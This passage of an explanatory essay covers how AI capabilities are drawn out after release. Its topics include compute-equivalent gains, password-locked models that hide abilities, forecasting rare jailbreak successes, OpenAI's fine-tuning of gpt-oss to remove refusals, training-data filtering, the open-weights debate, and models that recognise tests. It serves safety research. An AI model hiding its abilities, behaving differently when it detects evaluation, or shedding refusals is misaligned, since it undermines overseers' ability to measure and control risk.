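If 14 of 100 tricks passed, with a = 0.05 and w = 0.8, the estimate would be 0.09 / 0.75, or 12 percent. With only 100 tricks, the uncertainty range would be about 5 to 23 percent. The archive would also leave out tricks that people tried, found useless and never posted, so the rate among all tricks tried is probably lower.

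## Allowing for discoveries made after release, 2022 to 2026

A few community tricks have greatly changed what people could do with a model, even if most are useless. A company that tests a model before release therefore has to allow for methods nobody has thought of yet. Since 2022, researchers have tried to estimate how much such methods could add to a model's abilities, and to find them before outsiders do.

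### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

A company can predict a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, before training the model, because loss falls along a smooth curve as the company adds parameters, training text and computing power. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that particular abilities don't follow that curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent and the full model 80 percent. The researchers compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

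Part of that jump comes from the scoring. Suppose a three-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 20 percent of the time scores 0.8 percent. It scores 8 percent when its accuracy per digit reaches 43 percent, and 80 percent when it reaches 93 percent. Rylan Schaeffer, who later re-examined min-p, made this argument with two Stanford colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and showed that many sudden jumps became gradual when they gave partial credit.

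Giving partial credit on a test helps only people who are already testing the right ability. A language model accepts input on any subject, so even its developers may not know most of what it can do. Ganguli's group cited AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose players got it to discuss whatever they liked.

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, drew the same lesson from step-by-step prompting, writing that no known test could rule out "surprises like chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3" and that a company training a larger model was "buying a mystery box." Professional forecasters had also underestimated language models. In a 2021 competition with cash prizes, they predicted how well the models would do on two tests, and a year later the models had already passed the forecast for 2024.

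Matuschak's short note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* suggests that it may not be possible to evaluate a model reliably before release, because 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and Google's paper on the method. But AI Dungeon players found the method about two months after the GPT-3 paper. So although OpenAI's published tests missed the ability, many curious users might have found it in a trial of a few months before a wider release.

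### Whether the laboratories already knew

The available evidence suggests that the companies were not hiding prior knowledge of step-by-step prompting. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that GPT-3's developers "had not been aware" of the behavior. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, and Dario Amodei, a co-author, helped write the 2022 paper warning that developers might not know what their models could do. The GPT-3 paper reported poor arithmetic scores without mentioning that written steps would improve them.

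None of this is conclusive, because it comes from people at or close to the companies, and an employee could have tried the trick without writing it down.

The objection is clearly right about some other methods. Researchers had published four-bit quantization and weight averaging before hobbyists took them up, so any laboratory could have known about them. But private knowledge makes a release safer only if the people running the safety tests use it, and it doesn't help a government or customer who has only the published scores.

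### Converting a method into training compute

It is hard to compare a trick that adds ten points on a math test with one that adds five on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into the same unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the method.
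2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would produce a model able to reach the higher score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their figure for step-by-step prompting uses Google's PaLM models. The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. On GSM8K's word problems, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with written steps beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without them. Davidson's group took both models to have trained on 780 billion tokens, so

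C′ / C > (6 × 540 × 780) / (6 × 62 × 780) ≈ 9

On this test, written steps therefore helped at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute. Nine is a minimum because the smaller model outperformed the larger one.

The group did the same for other methods. The table lists the compute needed for any extra training as a share of the compute used in the original training, and the compute needed to run the model as a multiple of the usual amount.

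| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
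| A program that has the model plan, act and retry | over 10 on coding | none | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on math | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on math | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the methods studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. But a method could make no difference on some tasks. For instance, the model with tools had a translation program, but this did not improve its translations.

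The low training costs matter most for safety. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01 percent is $5,000, which a determined hobbyist could afford. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not cover work on this scale.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson's group ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored their methods. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made written steps look better by comparison, and data from newer models showed smaller gains. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps with a task, even if the method itself doesn't help much. The group also suspected that the gains from several methods would not simply multiply.

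The measure suits some community techniques better than others. In Sukthanker and Cameron's test, Qwen3-8B with repeated layers still scored below Qwen3-14B on the harder math problems. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, repeating layers improved those scores less than doubling the training compute would have. Quantization would usually count as a small loss because it lowers scores slightly, but it let far more people run LLaMA.

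### The elicitation gap and safety margins

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is what testers miss:

gap = best score anyone could get − best score the testers got

Testers know only the second number. The first also depends on what outsiders can change, because someone with the model's weights has more options than someone who can only type prompts.

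*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers typical requests well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well. A prompt telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a whole French dictionary is not, because the prompt itself supplies the ability. Robertson's repeated corrections in AI Dungeon came close to supplying the ability too.

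Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best methods available and treat the result as a minimum. They also recommended a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which included such a buffer, a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and it reached the warning level once it had passed half of the tasks.

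It is hard to know how large a buffer should be. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith by 61 points, so a buffer of 50 would have been too small. A buffer large enough to cover that gain would also restrict many harmless models. Narrowing the gap between the scores measured at release and those reached later would be more useful.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers normally can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt's group addressed this by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this "password-locked" model without the password and checked how much of its skill came back.

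Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and math. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains less information. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had a different password.

Training on poor examples, taken from the answers of a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the skill. The researchers thought this weakened the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which it fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version.

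They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. This recovered most of the performance in coding but often failed in math, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. A tester working with a model more capable than any available expert would have a similar problem, with no good examples to train on and possibly no way to recognize a good answer.

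These results are encouraging for a company that suspects a particular ability and can write good examples of it, but less so when the method is unexpected. For example, the model that Nye and colleagues fine-tuned did much better on polynomials when its training examples included the intermediate steps as well as the answers. A tester who had not thought of including those steps could have fine-tuned the model and still underestimated it.

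Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden by accident may be harder to recover. In an experiment with very small models, recovering a hidden ability took two to four times as many examples when the model had been trained to hide it from the start than when that training came later.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Some dangerous answers are rare rather than hidden. A company may test a few thousand prompts and then receive billions. A prompt that works once in 10,000 tries will look safe in most tests, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a

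1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

chance of at least one success.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each prompt, even if it had not yet given one. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows. If that probability is 10^(−k), k shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

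In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements. The value of k falls by a quarter between them, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling at that rate.

| Number of prompts | k | Chance for the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

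The real method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test sample. To check it, the group, mostly at Anthropic, had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts for the most effective prompt were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

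Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, rather than the chance that it would give any useful answer. The forecasts were also good in a smaller experiment with general answers.

The main limit is that both samples came from the same source, so the method can predict what happens when people send more prompts of the kind already tested, but not when they find a new kind of jailbreak. If OpenAI had applied it to direct arithmetic questions in 2020, it would have forecast that some direct questions would get somewhat luckier results, and missed the effect of asking Holo. The group acknowledges that real attackers adapt and that it did not study such changes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measures individual small probabilities more precisely, which could improve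 the inputs to such a forecast but would not remove this limit.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. Other companies had mostly reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates show little about what people can do with a model after downloading it, because a small amount of fine-tuning removes refusals.

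In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialized data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well on biology tasks with a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

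The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. The team compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

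The model's hacking skills hardly improved. The team trained it on 264 puzzles, but its gain on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, it completed none of the tasks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing helped only 4 percent of the time. Repeated attempts might have helped more, since the team estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles with 367 attempts at each.

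According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level. OpenAI released the weights.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it measured something close to what a capable attacker would have. OpenAI also used its own private training methods, which few outsiders could match. But the result is still only a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that they did not try putting back the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. They could test only the methods they had in 2025, while anyone who kept the model file can combine it with methods invented later. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model.

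### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A company doesn't have to guess every trick for drawing out a fact if its model never learned the fact. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. EleutherAI, whose volunteers had tested step-by-step arithmetic on GPT-3, did the work with the UK AI Security Institute.

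Their filter works in two stages. A program searches each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and lets through documents that contain fewer than two. A small language model then classifies those with two or more to determine which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

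The group trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and their other abilities did not suffer. The group then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas fine-tuning can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred.

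Users can still supply the information that filtering removed. When the researchers put it in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, just as a model could use information it found with a search engine. Another safeguard helped against this, but no defense they tested stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the training text on a subject may leave enough for a model to learn from. The two projects differed in too many other ways, including the size of the models, to show whether a stricter filter would have worked on gpt-oss.

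Even a perfect filter on training data would remove only knowledge. Step-by-step prompting improved GPT-3's arithmetic without giving it new facts, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by removing any particular set of documents.

### The dispute over open weights

If nobody can find every method in advance, it matters whether a company can respond to those found after release. OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 stopped most known jailbreaks, but Meta could do nothing similar to the copies of LLaMA that people had downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies."

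Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. A central reason was that a developer could not take back a release if somebody found a harmful use. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of open release, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers special access.

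In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accepted that developers can't withdraw open weights and can hardly monitor their use. But they argued that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Most studies of misuse had not made that comparison. They also stressed the benefits of letting many people study a model. The history of refusal training supports this point, since researchers needed the weights to discover how much that training depends on an answer's opening words.

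Outside testers can find a weakness in an open model, but they can't fix the copies other people already have. So their discoveries are more useful for the next model than for the one they tested.

Marginal risk, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, is a sensible standard for a single release but works less well for a series. If ten releases each raise the best open model's score on a dangerous task by three points, each looks minor, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognized this and recommended judging absolute risk as well. A comparison on release day also has an elicitation gap, because a method discovered later can help one model more than another. Early on, asking a model to write out its steps helped large models and often made small ones worse, so two models that seemed close when asked directly could be far apart once people knew the method.

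By 2025, companies were taking precautions without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. Both decisions allowed for what testers might have missed. They were easier for closed models, because the owners could keep selling access while they added safeguards.

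The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform, or what risks it will pose, in real use. The report adds that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Trying more prompting tricks during testing would not solve this problem if the model behaved differently whenever it recognized a test.

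### Agents that do the tinkering

Companies might narrow the gap by having AI agents do the trial and error that communities used to do. The clearest evidence that agents can take over such work comes from another hobby, decompilation, which means reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. Amateur developers have long decompiled old video games so that people can improve them or run them on new machines.

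The website decomp.dev, created in 2024, tracked many of these projects with progress bars that encouraged volunteers to keep going. In October 2026 its creator announced the end of the public index. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, attributed the closure to AI having made the work too easy. But the creator's own explanation, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, was that people were misusing the projects, notably with AI, and that this had destroyed their community side. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) likewise quoted a complaint about "bad actors". McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reported that some other decompilation communities had also given up by November.

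Decompilation suits agents unusually well. In the strict form that decomp.dev tracked, a volunteer writes source code, converts it into machine code and compares the result with the original game, and a piece is finished when the two match. An agent can run this comparison itself, so it can try thousands of versions without asking anyone whether it is getting closer.

A program can search for several of the techniques that amateurs discovered, because it can score every merge, every division of bits among a model's matrices and every block of repeated layers. Some of these searches were automated before agents worked well, including Sakana's merges in 2024 and Ng's scan of 3,240 blocks. A company could run such searches for weeks before a release, and could also have other models write jailbreaks, as Jones and colleagues did.

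An agent searching for new techniques would have to check its results carefully, because if it tests thousands of useless tricks, many will appear to work by chance. It would also have to decide what to search. Ng had already thought of repeating layers when the scan began, and kaiokendev tried several fixes that failed before compressing a model's positions. The AI Dungeon players weren't running a search when they asked one of the game's characters, a wolf goddess, to do arithmetic. The decompilation projects show that agents are good at reaching a goal someone has defined, but they don't show whether agents would notice an ability nobody had asked them to look for.

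Agents may make a company's testing more thorough, but outsiders have them too. If a company skips a search before release, a hobbyist with the model's weights may be able to complete it in a few days afterwards. Agents could therefore shorten the time between a release and the first unexpected discovery.
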